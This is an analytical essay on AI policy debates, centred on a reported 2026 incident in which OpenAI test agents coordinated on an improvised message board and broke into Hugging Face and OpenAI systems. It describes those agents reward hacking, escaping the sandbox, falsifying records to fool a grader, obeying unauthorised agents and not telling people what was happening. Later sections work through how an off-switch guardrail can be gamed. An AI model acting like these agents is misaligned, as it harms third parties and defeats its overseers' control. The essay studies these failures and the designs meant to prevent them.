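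Amodei answered the point about liability in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that compliance with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability, and that the public needs regulation "in addition to" liability. That rules out the exchange Sacks accused the companies of seeking. But Amodei wants companies to be liable only when they fail to take reasonable care. The European Union's tougher new rules apply strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness, to standalone software from 9 December 2026.

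### Coordination with China

In the last part of the plan, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. Amodei would start where everyone's interests coincide, for instance with a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. In the same essay, he asked the US government not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment for making them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres.

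*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry saw the essay as confirmation that the United States wants "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei accepts the need for Chinese cooperation while openly trying to widen America's lead over China.

Amodei wants both a slowdown and chip controls, and the two are compatible. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, recalls that in January Amodei thought a slowdown fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. That obstacle remained in September, but a country with a lead can slow down without falling behind until it has used up the lead, and chip controls make the lead longer. The same controls, however, give Beijing a reason to refuse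 the agreements that Amodei wants next. Still, the White House and China set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents later in September, which Amodei applauded.

The plan also rests on the belief that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds this belief "more asserted than demonstrated". Bauschard asks which capabilities such a lead would cover, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would turn into military domination.

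### What Anthropic has done since

On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which quantified pacing for the first time. He proposed that US law should require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. He also proposed that it should limit the speed of recursive self-improvement and let the government block models that pose an unacceptable risk.

The speed limit is the most original of these ideas. Amodei fears what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor with no human intervening or understanding what is going on. AI can't do this yet, but he thinks it may be able to soon. So he wants a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future ones. This would give people time to examine the model before it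 helps build the next.

Anthropic's own commitments are much smaller. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. It has also delayed a pretraining run by six weeks, though its other research continues.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated the effects of these measures in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). Its median estimate is that the six-week delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, presumably because researchers keep improving their methods in the meantime and so make up most of the lost time when training starts. Lifland thinks the figure is slightly too low. The 14-day wait would do more if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the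 automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. For a wait of 60 to 90 days, the estimated delays are about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. All of these estimates come from a model with wide margins of error, so the comparison between the measures is more reliable than any single number.

Häggström did a simpler calculation. He assumed that AI would slip out of Anthropic's control after six more generations of Claude, and that all progress would stop during each 14-day wait, which gives a total delay of 84 days. He meant the assumption about the waits to be generous, and Lifland's much smaller estimates suggest that it was. Häggström now thinks the driver in the fog is slowing to 85 km/h, and he argues that anyone on course to destroy the world must take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do.

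That duty follows easily if disaster is the likely result of Anthropic's work, as Häggström believes. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risk very small, and that a company that drops out loses its influence over the others. But even if he is right, the pledges look inadequate. He wrote in September that a swarm might be able to seize the internet as early as March 2027, and a delay of 2 or 3 days would do nothing to prevent that. The best argument for the 14-day wait is Lifland's, that it lets a company practise a technique it may later need on a larger scale.

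Lifland would go much further. He thinks making the risk very small would require slowing down for many years, far longer than America's lead over China allows, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He wants AI companies to pause their research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that the United States is serious, with negotiations to follow.

In *Part 2* Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". A week later, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported that he would support a verifiable global freeze that included China. This concession is larger than it may appear because it leaves feasibility as his main objection. He still opposes a pause by the United States alone, which is Lifland's proposed first step.

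## Were the rogue AI incidents failures of engineering or of alignment?

They were failures of both. LeCun is right that OpenAI could have prevented the most serious incident, the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, with better security and closer supervision. He is wrong that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". Their instructions ruled out what they did, and many noted this in their reasoning and carried on.

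In his remark to Forlini about leaky sandboxes, LeCun claimed that better containment would have prevented the harm and that the agents followed their instructions. His "zero concerns" also implies that nothing about the agents' goals needs explaining. He could be right about any one of these three points and wrong about the others.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The incident began when OpenAI tested how well its models could break into software, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. Each task gives an agent a program and tells it about one weakness in it. The agent has to use the weakness to reach a hidden piece of data, called a flag, which proves that it got in. OpenAI ran the test without many of the safeguards it puts on its products, to measure the models' full ability. The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet access, and OpenAI intended each to work alone.

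Many of the tasks were impossible because the weakness didn't lead to the flag. ExploitGym's designers did not intend this, but estimate that it affects 30 to 40% of the target programs. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any model.

Agents that got stuck began looking for ways to cheat. On 8 July some of them discovered they could leave notes for one another in an internal service that supplied their software packages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on this improvised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. They shared discoveries, divided up the work and gave each other orders. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved.

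Within hours the agents had a way to work out the flags without using the weaknesses they had been told about. But some had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would also check how they got each flag and fail them for cheating, so they tried to fool the grader. About 700 agents eventually joined an attack on Hugging Face, mostly to look for records of earlier tests that would show how the grader worked.

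The agents were trying to defeat a check that did not exist. OpenAI's version of the test required only the correct flag, so they could have received full marks days earlier by submitting what they already had.

By 13 July the agents had run commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, taken credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. The agents then attacked OpenAI, and on 19 July they gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI says this did not affect its products or its customers' data.

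Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, largely with the help of its own AI tools, and locked the remaining agents out on 13 July. It announced the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attackers had reached any of OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own agents until 20 July, after an alert about odd activity in its systems. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

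The attack might have gone further. Early on 12 July, before anyone had decided to stop the agents, a large share of them stopped running at the same moment, including all the main coordinators. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that some outside process shut them down unexpectedly.

The attack was carried out by many separate agents running on two models, though press reports sometimes understate their number. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*, for example, attributes more than 17,600 hacking actions to two agents. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. The other 5% or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is sold to the public, although these copies lacked some of the usual safeguards. The involvement of a publicly available model makes it harder to dismiss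 the incident as the behaviour of one strange prototype.

### Would better containment have prevented it?

Engineering almost certainly failed, and most of the evidence for this comes from OpenAI. The company cut its agents off from the internet but let them use a package service that was connected to it. Many agents shared that service, which METR understands was not specifically designed to keep different users' activity apart. This arrangement was weak even before anyone found a flaw in the software.

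OpenAI also had plenty of warning, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out in its headline. The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives the sequence:

- On 12 May, during training, an agent left a note in the package service asking other agents for a missing file.
- In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to.
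- On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and its message board, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 4 July the agents' activity overwhelmed the package service and it went down. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the message board, and resumed testing on 7 July.

The agents had a new message board the next day. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the board or understand how much communication between agents mattered. OpenAI's account explains the decision to resume, but it also describes bad management.

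OpenAI already had monitors, too, which are AI systems that read other models' reasoning and flag suspicious steps. It used them on much of its work but not on these tests. The company believes its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Those are the monitors it had in August, after weeks of investigation, so hindsight may have influenced the estimate. But even a much worse monitor would probably have flagged hundreds of agents discussing how to attack another company.

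LeCun's word "leaky" is therefore a plain description, and "horribly designed" is harsher but defensible. OpenAI replies that it had tested the sandbox and that the agents combined several previously unknown software flaws. Security engineers can't repair a flaw they don't know about, but they can assume that such flaws exist and build several independent barriers, which OpenAI says it is now doing. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, also has a low opinion of the laboratories' engineering. He complained to Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that many of the young people at these companies have never done disciplined work on real products.

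Bessent, the Treasury secretary, similarly called the incident the "responsibility of OpenAI management". Management was responsible, but that doesn't explain why the agents carried out the attack.

OpenAI's most striking evidence that the attack was preventable also points to a problem with the agents. After the incident, the company measured how often its models compromised computer systems they should not have touched during ExploitGym tests. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the software and system prompt that OpenAI uses in its products. A system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user's request, makes the model less likely to look for holes in a sandbox but doesn't close them.

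That result is preliminary, and it comes from a company with an interest in showing that its products are safer than its experiments. A hundredfold reduction also might not be enough, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and a single one was able to start the message board.

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The events of early July support them up to a point, since OpenAI closed the routes it knew about and the agents found others almost at once. LeCun could fairly answer that OpenAI had patched a bad design when it should have replaced it. But even a good design has to hold against thousands of agents that work around the clock and share what they find, including as they become better hackers. Amodei extrapolates from that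 trend when he forecasts a swarm that could take over the internet.

A more basic limit is that containment suits tests much better than ordinary use. People buy agents to send emails, change code and place orders. A sandbox that stopped an agent from affecting anything outside it would make the agent useless for most of this work, so customers have to rely partly on the agent itself to stay within its task.

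### Did the agents do what they were asked?

According to METR, the instructions limited an agent to the weakness named in its task and warned that it would fail if it used anything else. Breaking into the target program by another route was already against the rules, and breaking into another company went further beyond them.

The agents' chains of thought, the text that models produce as they work through a problem, show that many of them had understood this. One agent wrote: "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another observed that attacking an outside company was beyond the task's intended scope, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In the transcripts METR checked for this, it found no agent that had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the test.

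Some agents refused. One looked at the message board, called what it saw there "clearly unethical", and added, "We won't." Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, saying this would be manipulating a real person. These refusals weaken LeCun's account. The agents that refused had the same sort of task and the same leaky sandbox as the agents that attacked, so the leak can't fully explain the attack.

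No agent is known to have told a human what was going on. METR searched all its transcripts for agents that considered doing so and found between three and six, none of which told anyone. One decided that reporting some exposed credentials was not its task. Others saw no way to reach a person and did not look for one.

METR's evidence has limits. Three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they had to leave most of the reading to an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It was one of the two models involved in the attack, and the researchers say they can't rule out that it misled them. OpenAI chose which dates the investigation would cover and could remove confidential details from the report. METR took no payment but used about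 $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing for free.

These are good reasons to doubt METR's percentages, but much weaker reasons to doubt its answer about the instructions, because OpenAI agrees with that answer. In its own summary, OpenAI calls the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". OpenAI might have preferred to attribute the incidents to clever machines rather than careless managers, but it also admits the carelessness at length in its reports.

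LeCun's best defence is that the agents were obeying each other. METR concedes that agents may have treated requests on the message board as instructions, and OpenAI had trained its models to work in teams. In one exchange, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because the user had not asked for that. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as permission, writing "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!"

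This is part of the explanation, but it isn't enough to support the claim. OpenAI had not given the second agent any authority, and an agent that accepts orders from anyone who posts them is not doing what its developers asked. Obedience was not the usual motive either. METR had an AI classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack when it was busiest, and only 25 of them mentioned an assignment or a division of labour.

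### What training for a score does

LeCun's statement becomes much more plausible if "asked" means "trained". Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. These adjustments depend only on the score, so if cheating scores well, the model learns to cheat, even if every engineer on the project would object.

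Researchers call this reward hacking. About ten years ago, OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game in which hitting targets earned points. The agent learned to hit the same few targets over and over instead of finishing the race. In this case the result was funny, and anyone watching could see the problem.

OpenAI found less obvious cases when it reviewed the training of the model behind the July attack. In one, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but could send inputs to a hidden copy and compare the results with those from its own version. The agent used a flaw in this setup to get the hidden copy and submitted it as its own work. The copy matched perfectly, so the agent earned a high score, and training made this kind of theft more likely.

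In another case, the agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a practice social network. The website had no setting for the time, so the agent explored its surroundings, gave itself full control of the machine and changed the time from there. It did exactly what the task required, but it also learned that taking over the computer works when a tool is missing.

OpenAI never intended to teach this kind of probing. Its training runs are so large that some tasks are broken, and an agent given a broken task can often score only by breaking something else. The company's records show that probing became more common during one of the training runs that went into the model. OpenAI says only that this "may have contributed" to the July attack, which is reasonable because a rising trend in training doesn't prove what caused a particular decision months later. But the July attack closely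 resembled the behavior in training, because agents with impossible tasks again searched the systems they could reach for a way around them.

So an agent can do what it was trained to do without doing what it was asked. Suppose a school pays its teachers according to their pupils' exam results, and some teachers begin changing wrong answers on the answer sheets. The pay scheme explains the cheating, and the head teacher should have foreseen it, but the head did not ask them to cheat.

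LeCun is probably right if he means that the agents' training explains their behaviour, but then he is describing misalignment of the same kind as in Amodei's example of an imaginary cleaning robot.

### Do the agents' goals need explaining?

Here, a goal is whatever an agent keeps working towards when something gets in its way, whether or not software can really want anything.

The pursuit of a high score explains much of what happened in July, but not all of it. Some agents gave up their own chances to help others, by running experiments that were likely to crash their own programs or by ending their runs early so that the rest could learn how the grader responded. Other agents recruited them for this and sometimes pressed them hard. One agent with a lot of working time left worried that it was throwing away its chance, but decided that the sacrifice was "rational" because its own prospects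 were "maybe already near zero."

Amodei's picture of a fanatically devoted collective draws on behaviour like this, and it is partly fair. METR found many agents whose reasoning mentioned helping their "peers", and hardly any that tried to benefit from the others' work without contributing. But many of the agents that volunteered to sacrifice themselves were giving up little, because they thought the grader would disqualify them anyway for having already seen their flag by an illegitimate route. The agents also quarrelled, ignored requests to pause and got in each other's way. OpenAI suspects that they learned the benefits of cooperation in training, where models worked together through an official channel, and kept cooperating where nobody had allowed it.

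Accounts also differ over what the agents were after. OpenAI and The Decoder describe an attempt to find or steal the answers to the test. METR thinks most agents were more interested in the grader. In its sample of 100, an AI classified about 60 as mainly trying to learn about the grader and about 30 as mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The exact split is unreliable because the two motives overlap and METR had no time to check the AI's classifications carefully. The disagreement still suggests that the agents' goals were not obvious even to people who could read their reasoning.

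The evidence about deception is more favourable to LeCun. The agents put a lot of effort into falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts METR examined contain false entries. All the false entries METR found were small tests, and the agents' reasoning behind them was about fooling the automatic grader. METR found little sign of agents trying to hide from people, though some disguised malicious changes at Hugging Face with harmless-looking labels. On this evidence, the agents were cheating in an exam and showed no hostility to humanity, so describing the incident as an attempted uprising goes well beyond the record.

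Hugging Face suffered the same intrusion either way. If the agents' goals needed no attention, better sandboxes and monitors would be enough. But OpenAI is also changing how it trains its models. It now rewards them for recognising that a task is broken and stopping, and it is teaching them to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them.

LeCun could say that this is engineering too, and in a sense it is, because people build the training process and can improve it. The argument then becomes about how well engineers know how to fix the failure, rather than whether to call it engineering or alignment. They have decades of experience in isolating computers from one another, but their record with reward hacking is poorer. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the hacks it has seen, but that some slip through and the problem is present in all of today's leading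 language models. The break-in at Hugging Face can fairly be called "totally preventable", but nobody has yet shown that the same is true of the behaviour behind it.

### Incidents elsewhere

Amodei acknowledged in his September essay that incidents like OpenAI's, though milder, had happened at Anthropic, and METR mentions reports of improvised message boards in incidents involving other companies' agents. Anthropic's incidents deserve the same treatment as OpenAI's. A company that asks the whole industry to slow down for safety has no excuse for agents that get out of bounds, and LeCun's complaint about the laboratories' grasp of security applied to more than OpenAI.

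If several companies' agents misbehave in similar ways, one badly built sandbox can't be the whole cause. But the companies might all be careless about security, as LeCun believes, or they might all be training the same faults into their models. An incident that involves both a leak and a misbehaving agent doesn't help much in telling these explanations apart.

A case without a leak would be more informative, and much of the cheating that OpenAI describes needs no leak. OpenAI says the vast majority involves finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history, the record of earlier drafts of its code. Even a perfect sandbox would not stop an agent from finding the answer in files it was given, because the agent would not have to escape.

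Cheating of this sort usually does less damage than a break-in, but it is harder to rule out. OpenAI points out that developers often want an agent to find shortcuts, which makes it difficult to distinguish acceptable shortcuts from cheating during training. Better security doesn't help developers tell them apart, because both can happen inside the sandbox.

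## Why does LeCun think AI will not try to take control?

LeCun thinks an AI system will seek control over people only if somebody designs it to, and that nobody sensible would. Since 2019 he has defended this view with four claims: intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate, designers choose a machine's objectives, progress is gradual enough for people to correct mistakes, and engineers can make AI safe as they made jet aircraft safe. The first claim is largely true, and his best critics don't deny it. They argue that a machine with an ordinary job could still have a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if it had no wish to dominate anyone.

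### Intelligence without ambition

LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American article, that intelligence doesn't by itself create a drive to dominate. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, and say the goal has to come from somewhere else. They argue that AI systems have no survival instinct because they never went through natural selection, which built the goal of survival into animals' nervous systems. In their view, people expect intelligent machines to be domineering because intelligence helped individuals dominate among our primate ancestors.

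Evidence from other animals suggests that intelligence doesn't necessarily come with a drive to dominate. Orangutans are among the most intelligent animals, yet they live mostly alone and the females don't seek dominance. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight over mates. LeCun and Zador conclude that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. In 2023 LeCun called the fear of an AI takeover "a projection of human nature on machines", as Taylor reported.

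This is a good answer to *The Terminator*, in which a defence computer becomes self-aware and starts a nuclear war, and to anyone who thinks a machine must become ambitious once it is clever enough. But the animals show only that intelligence can exist without a drive to dominate, not that the machines companies build will lack one. A solitary ape has little use for power over other apes, whereas a machine that runs a business might gain a lot from power over its competitors, its suppliers and the people who can shut it down.

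### The coffee robot

Instrumental convergence is the claim that many different goals give an agent the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. These subgoals are called instrumental because they are useful for reaching other goals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro described the problem in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later named it. An AI system will usually be better at curing a disease or making paperclips if it has more computing power and more money, and it won't do the job at all if someone turns it off or gives it a different goal. Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard textbook on AI, gives the example of a robot that can't fetch coffee if it has been switched off.

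Russell put this to LeCun in an online debate soon after the *Terminator* article appeared. He described a toy problem in which a robot earns a reward only for fetching coffee. A person nearby has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot can press a button that switches off the person. Even without hatred, ambition or a survival instinct, the robot gets the highest expected reward by pressing the button, because doing so removes a chance of failure and loses no reward.

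Zador replied that attacking people is a poor plan in the real world because they retaliate. He added that a robot powerful enough not to fear retaliation could instead put an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. Zador was right that killing is rarely the easiest way to stay switched on. But as Russell noticed, Zador conceded his point with the forcefield example, because a robot that nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes safety researchers want to prevent.

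LeCun said he understood the argument perfectly well. He thought it mattered only in a fantasy world where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines and stupid enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He gave several reasons not to worry:

- Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to stay on.
- Designers would put safeguards into the objective, and would add more when they saw unexpected bad behaviour.
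- Even a very intelligent machine is open to physical attack. A virus is far less intelligent than a person but can still kill one.
- A second machine built only to stop the first would win, given similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones.

The point about delivered coffee applies to errands but not to jobs that never end, such as running a power grid or managing a pension fund, and companies will probably want to automate many of those. The specialised guard is also less reassuring than it sounds, since somebody has to get the guard's objective right too.

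LeCun told journalists in 2023 that even a superhuman system would run in a data centre with an off switch. That gives people a real advantage, but the switch only helps if the operator knows that its own machines are the problem. In July 2026, OpenAI took a week after Hugging Face had locked out the intruders on its systems to work out that they were OpenAI's own agents.

The last point, about safeguards, matters most. LeCun compared Russell's worry to saying that cars without brakes would kill people. He agreed that they would, but asked why anyone would leave out the brakes. So he accepts that a capable machine given an objective without safeguards could be dangerous. He and Russell disagree about whether designers know how to build those safeguards.

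### Who chooses the objectives?

LeCun and Zador wrote that AI can serve "whatever goals we set for it". In the debate, LeCun argued that controlling machines will be much easier than controlling people, because engineers can change a machine's objective directly, while parents and governments can shape a person's behaviour only through education, rewards and punishments.

LeCun gave Facebook, his employer at the time, as an example. Several years earlier it had stopped choosing posts to maximise clicks, and more recently it had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell thought the same example proved his own point, because a company full of able engineers had given the wrong objective to a system that wasn't especially clever but reached billions of people. LeCun thought this unremarkable, since people correct bad incentives all the time. He agreed that nobody can predict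 every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, and concluded that engineers must be able to update a machine's objectives.

Both men have a point about Facebook, but a more capable system would be harder to correct. Facebook's software had no means of preventing the change. A machine that plans ahead could predict that a new objective would stop it from achieving its present one, which would give it the same kind of reason to resist correction as to resist being switched off. Engineers can easily update such a machine's objective only if they have already solved the problem of resistance.

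A more immediate difficulty is that developers of current AI systems mostly don't write the systems' objectives. Bengio compares training an AI system to raising a baby tiger, whose keepers choose its experiences but can't know what sort of adult it will become. He told the World Economic Forum (2026) that AI systems have "goals that we did not put in". OpenAI's agents are a fair example, since the company chose how to score them in training and ended up with rule-breaking it hadn't chosen.

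LeCun largely agrees that current systems are unsafe. In February 2026, Bengio told a summit in Delhi that AI should make predictions without having any goal, as an idealised scientist would, because goals might give it dangerous drives. LeCun published a reply, which the blog post *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that no system can do anything useful without an objective, and that language models are "intrinsically unsafe" because they have none and merely imitate the people who wrote their training text. He instead recommended machines that can only pursue the goals people give them, within safety limits they cannot break.

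LeCun's claim that designers choose an AI's objectives is therefore about machines he would like to see built. He and Bengio both say it is false of the systems companies sell today.

### How LeCun's design works

LeCun calls his proposal objective-driven AI. He described it at length in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, which Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) previewed. The clearest account of the safety mechanism comes from LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides of a lecture at Harvard. The system works in a loop:

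1. A perception module turns what the sensors pick up into a simplified description of the world, with help from memory.
2. An actor module proposes a sequence of actions.
3. The world model predicts the state of the world after each action.
4. A task objective measures how far the predicted result is from the goal. Guardrail objectives, which are terms that penalise or forbid harmful outcomes, add a cost for any harm along the way.
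5. The system searches for the sequence with the lowest total cost, carries out its first action, looks at the world again and repeats the process.

In symbols, the system chooses its actions to minimise C(s_T) + G(s_1) + G(s_2) + … + G(s_T), where s_t is the predicted state after t actions, C is the task cost and G is the sum of the guardrail costs. Because G applies to every state and not only the last, a dangerous route raises the total even if the robot ends up somewhere safe. Engineers already use this kind of planning, called model predictive control, to control machines. LeCun wants to extend it to far more situations by having the world model learn from experience, largely by watching video.

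In a LinkedIn post in August 2025, quoted by The Decoder, LeCun gave examples of simple guardrails. One is that a robot should not swing its arm when people are nearby, especially if it is holding a kitchen knife. If a robot has to put a knife away, the quickest plan might swing the arm past somebody at the counter, and the world model predicts how close the blade will come. The guardrail adds a large penalty to that plan, so a slower plan, in which the robot waits for the person to move, has a lower total penalty.

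For longer tasks, the system plans at several levels. LeCun's example is a trip from his New York University office to Paris. At the top level, the system plans to reach the airport and catch a flight, and at the next level it plans to go down to the street and find a taxi. Guardrails apply at every level.

LeCun wants safety to come "by design, not by fine-tuning". Developers fine-tune a chatbot by training it further on examples of good behaviour, after which it usually refuses dangerous requests, but nothing forces it to. In LeCun's system, guardrails would score every plan before the machine acted. *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026) quotes him explaining his reasoning in Seoul in October 2026, when he asked how anyone can make sure a system will act safely if it can't predict the consequences of its own actions. That is a serious argument, and his design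 would also let engineers look at the scores and see why the machine preferred one plan to another.

LeCun's argument depends on somebody writing the guardrails. The knife rule can be written, because cameras can measure the distance between a blade and a person. The two guardrails that LeCun put first, submission to humans and empathy, are more ambitious and much harder to write. His LinkedIn post was a reply to Hinton, who thinks it is only a matter of time before AI becomes power-hungry enough to threaten people, according to Fortune (2025). Hinton wanted companies to give their models "maternal instincts". TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are* quotes LeCun's answer that this was a simplified version of what he had been proposing for years.

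A camera can't measure empathy directly, so in his 2022 paper LeCun suggests a cost that falls when the machine perceives joy in people nearby or receives their praise. But a planner searches for the easiest way to reduce a cost, and that might be drugging people until they smile and say thank you, rather than being kind to them. LeCun could add a guardrail against drugging people, but he might then need another for whatever the planner found next.

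Steve Byrnes, who works full time on how to give AI good motives, shares LeCun's doubts about language models and many of his expectations about what will replace them. He still concludes in *Munk AI debate* that LeCun's approach would produce human-level machines that pursue their own interests "with callous disregard for humanity". Byrnes may be too confident about a machine nobody has built, but he has identified the part of the design LeCun has explained least.

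The design also weakens the argument about survival instincts. It includes a permanent "intrinsic cost", which Meta AI describes as a measure of the machine's discomfort. Damage to the machine is one thing that raises it. This is practical, since a robot that ignores damage will soon break. But LeCun and Zador had said that AI would lack a survival instinct because it didn't evolve, and here the designers would be giving it a mild one.

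### The off switch in numbers

A small calculation shows how much a guardrail can do. Suppose a robot's task is worth V, and there is a probability p that someone will switch the robot off before it finishes. The robot can disable the switch, but if it does, the guardrail detects this with probability q and imposes a penalty P.

If the robot leaves the switch alone, it can expect (1 − p)V. If it disables the switch, it is certain to finish and can expect V − qP. So it leaves the switch alone only if (1 − p)V is greater than V − qP, which simplifies to

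qP > pV.

The left-hand side is the robot's expected loss from tampering, and the right-hand side is its expected loss from the switch. The table uses p = 0.1 throughout.

| Value of the task (V) | Penalty (P) | How reliably the guardrail must recognise tampering (q) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | More than 0.1 |
| 5 | 1 | More than 0.5 |
| 20 | 1 | More than 2, which is impossible |
| 20 | 10 | More than 0.2 |
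| 20 | 1,000 | More than 0.002 |

This partly supports LeCun's claim in the 2019 debate that instrumental subgoals are much weaker drives than hardwired objectives, and the formula makes the claim precise. A probability can't exceed 1, so the robot never gains more than V by disabling the switch, while designers can make the penalty P as large as they like. With a penalty of 1,000, even a guardrail that detects tampering only once in 100 attempts is enough to protect the switch.

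Russell can point out that the robot has a reason to disable the switch even though nobody gave it a survival instinct, and that the reason gets stronger as the task becomes more valuable. With a penalty of 1, a guardrail that easily protects the switch when the task is fetching coffee can't protect it at all when the task is worth 20 times as much. Even a penalty of 1,000 doesn't help if q is zero, because the penalty is multiplied by q. And q is above zero only for kinds of tampering that the guardrail can recognise.

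The robot makes this worse by searching for the plan with the lowest expected loss. Suppose there are ten ways to keep the robot running, and the guardrail recognises each of the first nine as tampering 99% of the time. The tenth is to persuade the owner to take a holiday, which the guardrail recognises as tampering only once in 10,000 times. With a penalty of 1,000, the holiday plan has an expected loss of 0.1, compared with 2 for leaving the switch in play, so the robot recommends the holiday. The guardrail's protection therefore depends on the plan it is least likely to recognise, and a better planner is more likely to find that plan.

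Designers can't raise the penalty without limit, because guardrails also mistake harmless actions for forbidden ones. If there is a 1% chance that the guardrail will mistake dusting the switch for tampering with it, a penalty of 1,000 becomes an expected penalty of 10 for dusting, and the robot won't dust there unless the job is worth more than 10. Customers would complain about a robot that refused ordinary work, and the manufacturer would be tempted to lower the penalty.

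LeCun's slides include an option that would help, which is to judge each plan by its worst possible outcome instead of the average. The full penalty then counts whenever the world model predicts any chance that the guardrail will react, even if q is tiny. But the worst outcome of leaving the switch alone is that somebody uses it and the robot achieves nothing, so the robot will still tamper with the switch whenever V is larger than P. Worst-case planning therefore needs a large penalty, and it still fails if the robot tampers in a way that the guardrail doesn't recognise at all.

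Russell prefers to change V. In his approach, the machine is uncertain about what people want, so it treats a person reaching for the switch as evidence that the task has become harmful and that V may be negative. If it concludes this, it has a reason to let itself be switched off. This approach avoids having to list every kind of tampering, but the machine must be good at learning what people want, which is also hard.

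### Is anyone using this design?

The AI systems causing the present alarm don't use LeCun's full design. In June 2023 he told The Hub, a Canadian news site, that he had a potential solution "which we haven't built. So we don't know if it works". The year before, Meta AI had listed several details of the design that nobody had worked out, including how to train the module that predicts future costs. AMI Labs is now developing the world models that the design needs.

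Some language-model systems have moved partway towards the design LeCun proposes. In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss systems that produce many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best. LeCun says these are no longer pure language models, because a pure one does no search. But picking the best of several answers falls well short of predicting what an action will do to the world, and he describes nothing in these systems equivalent to a guardrail that the machine cannot change.

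The design therefore can't show that current agents are safe, and LeCun himself has said different things about their safety. In 2023 he said that people who call language models unsafe "are right", but that such models are not the future (Kahn, 2023, *Meta’s chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers ‘preposterous’*). In his February 2026 post he again called them unsafe. Eight months later, in Seoul, he said that developers can fine-tune them not to give dangerous answers (박). He may have meant that fine-tuning is good enough for chatbots, which only talk, and not for agents. But he was arguing against a slowdown, and much of the case for a slowdown is about agents.

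In 2019 LeCun had a better argument for the safety of existing systems. He told Russell that essentially no AI system was autonomous. He said developers trained a system in advance to meet an objective, and it then did its task without reference to that objective, so it couldn't find new ways to meet it. That was a fair description of a program that labels photographs, but it doesn't fit agents that spent days devising ways to fool a grader.

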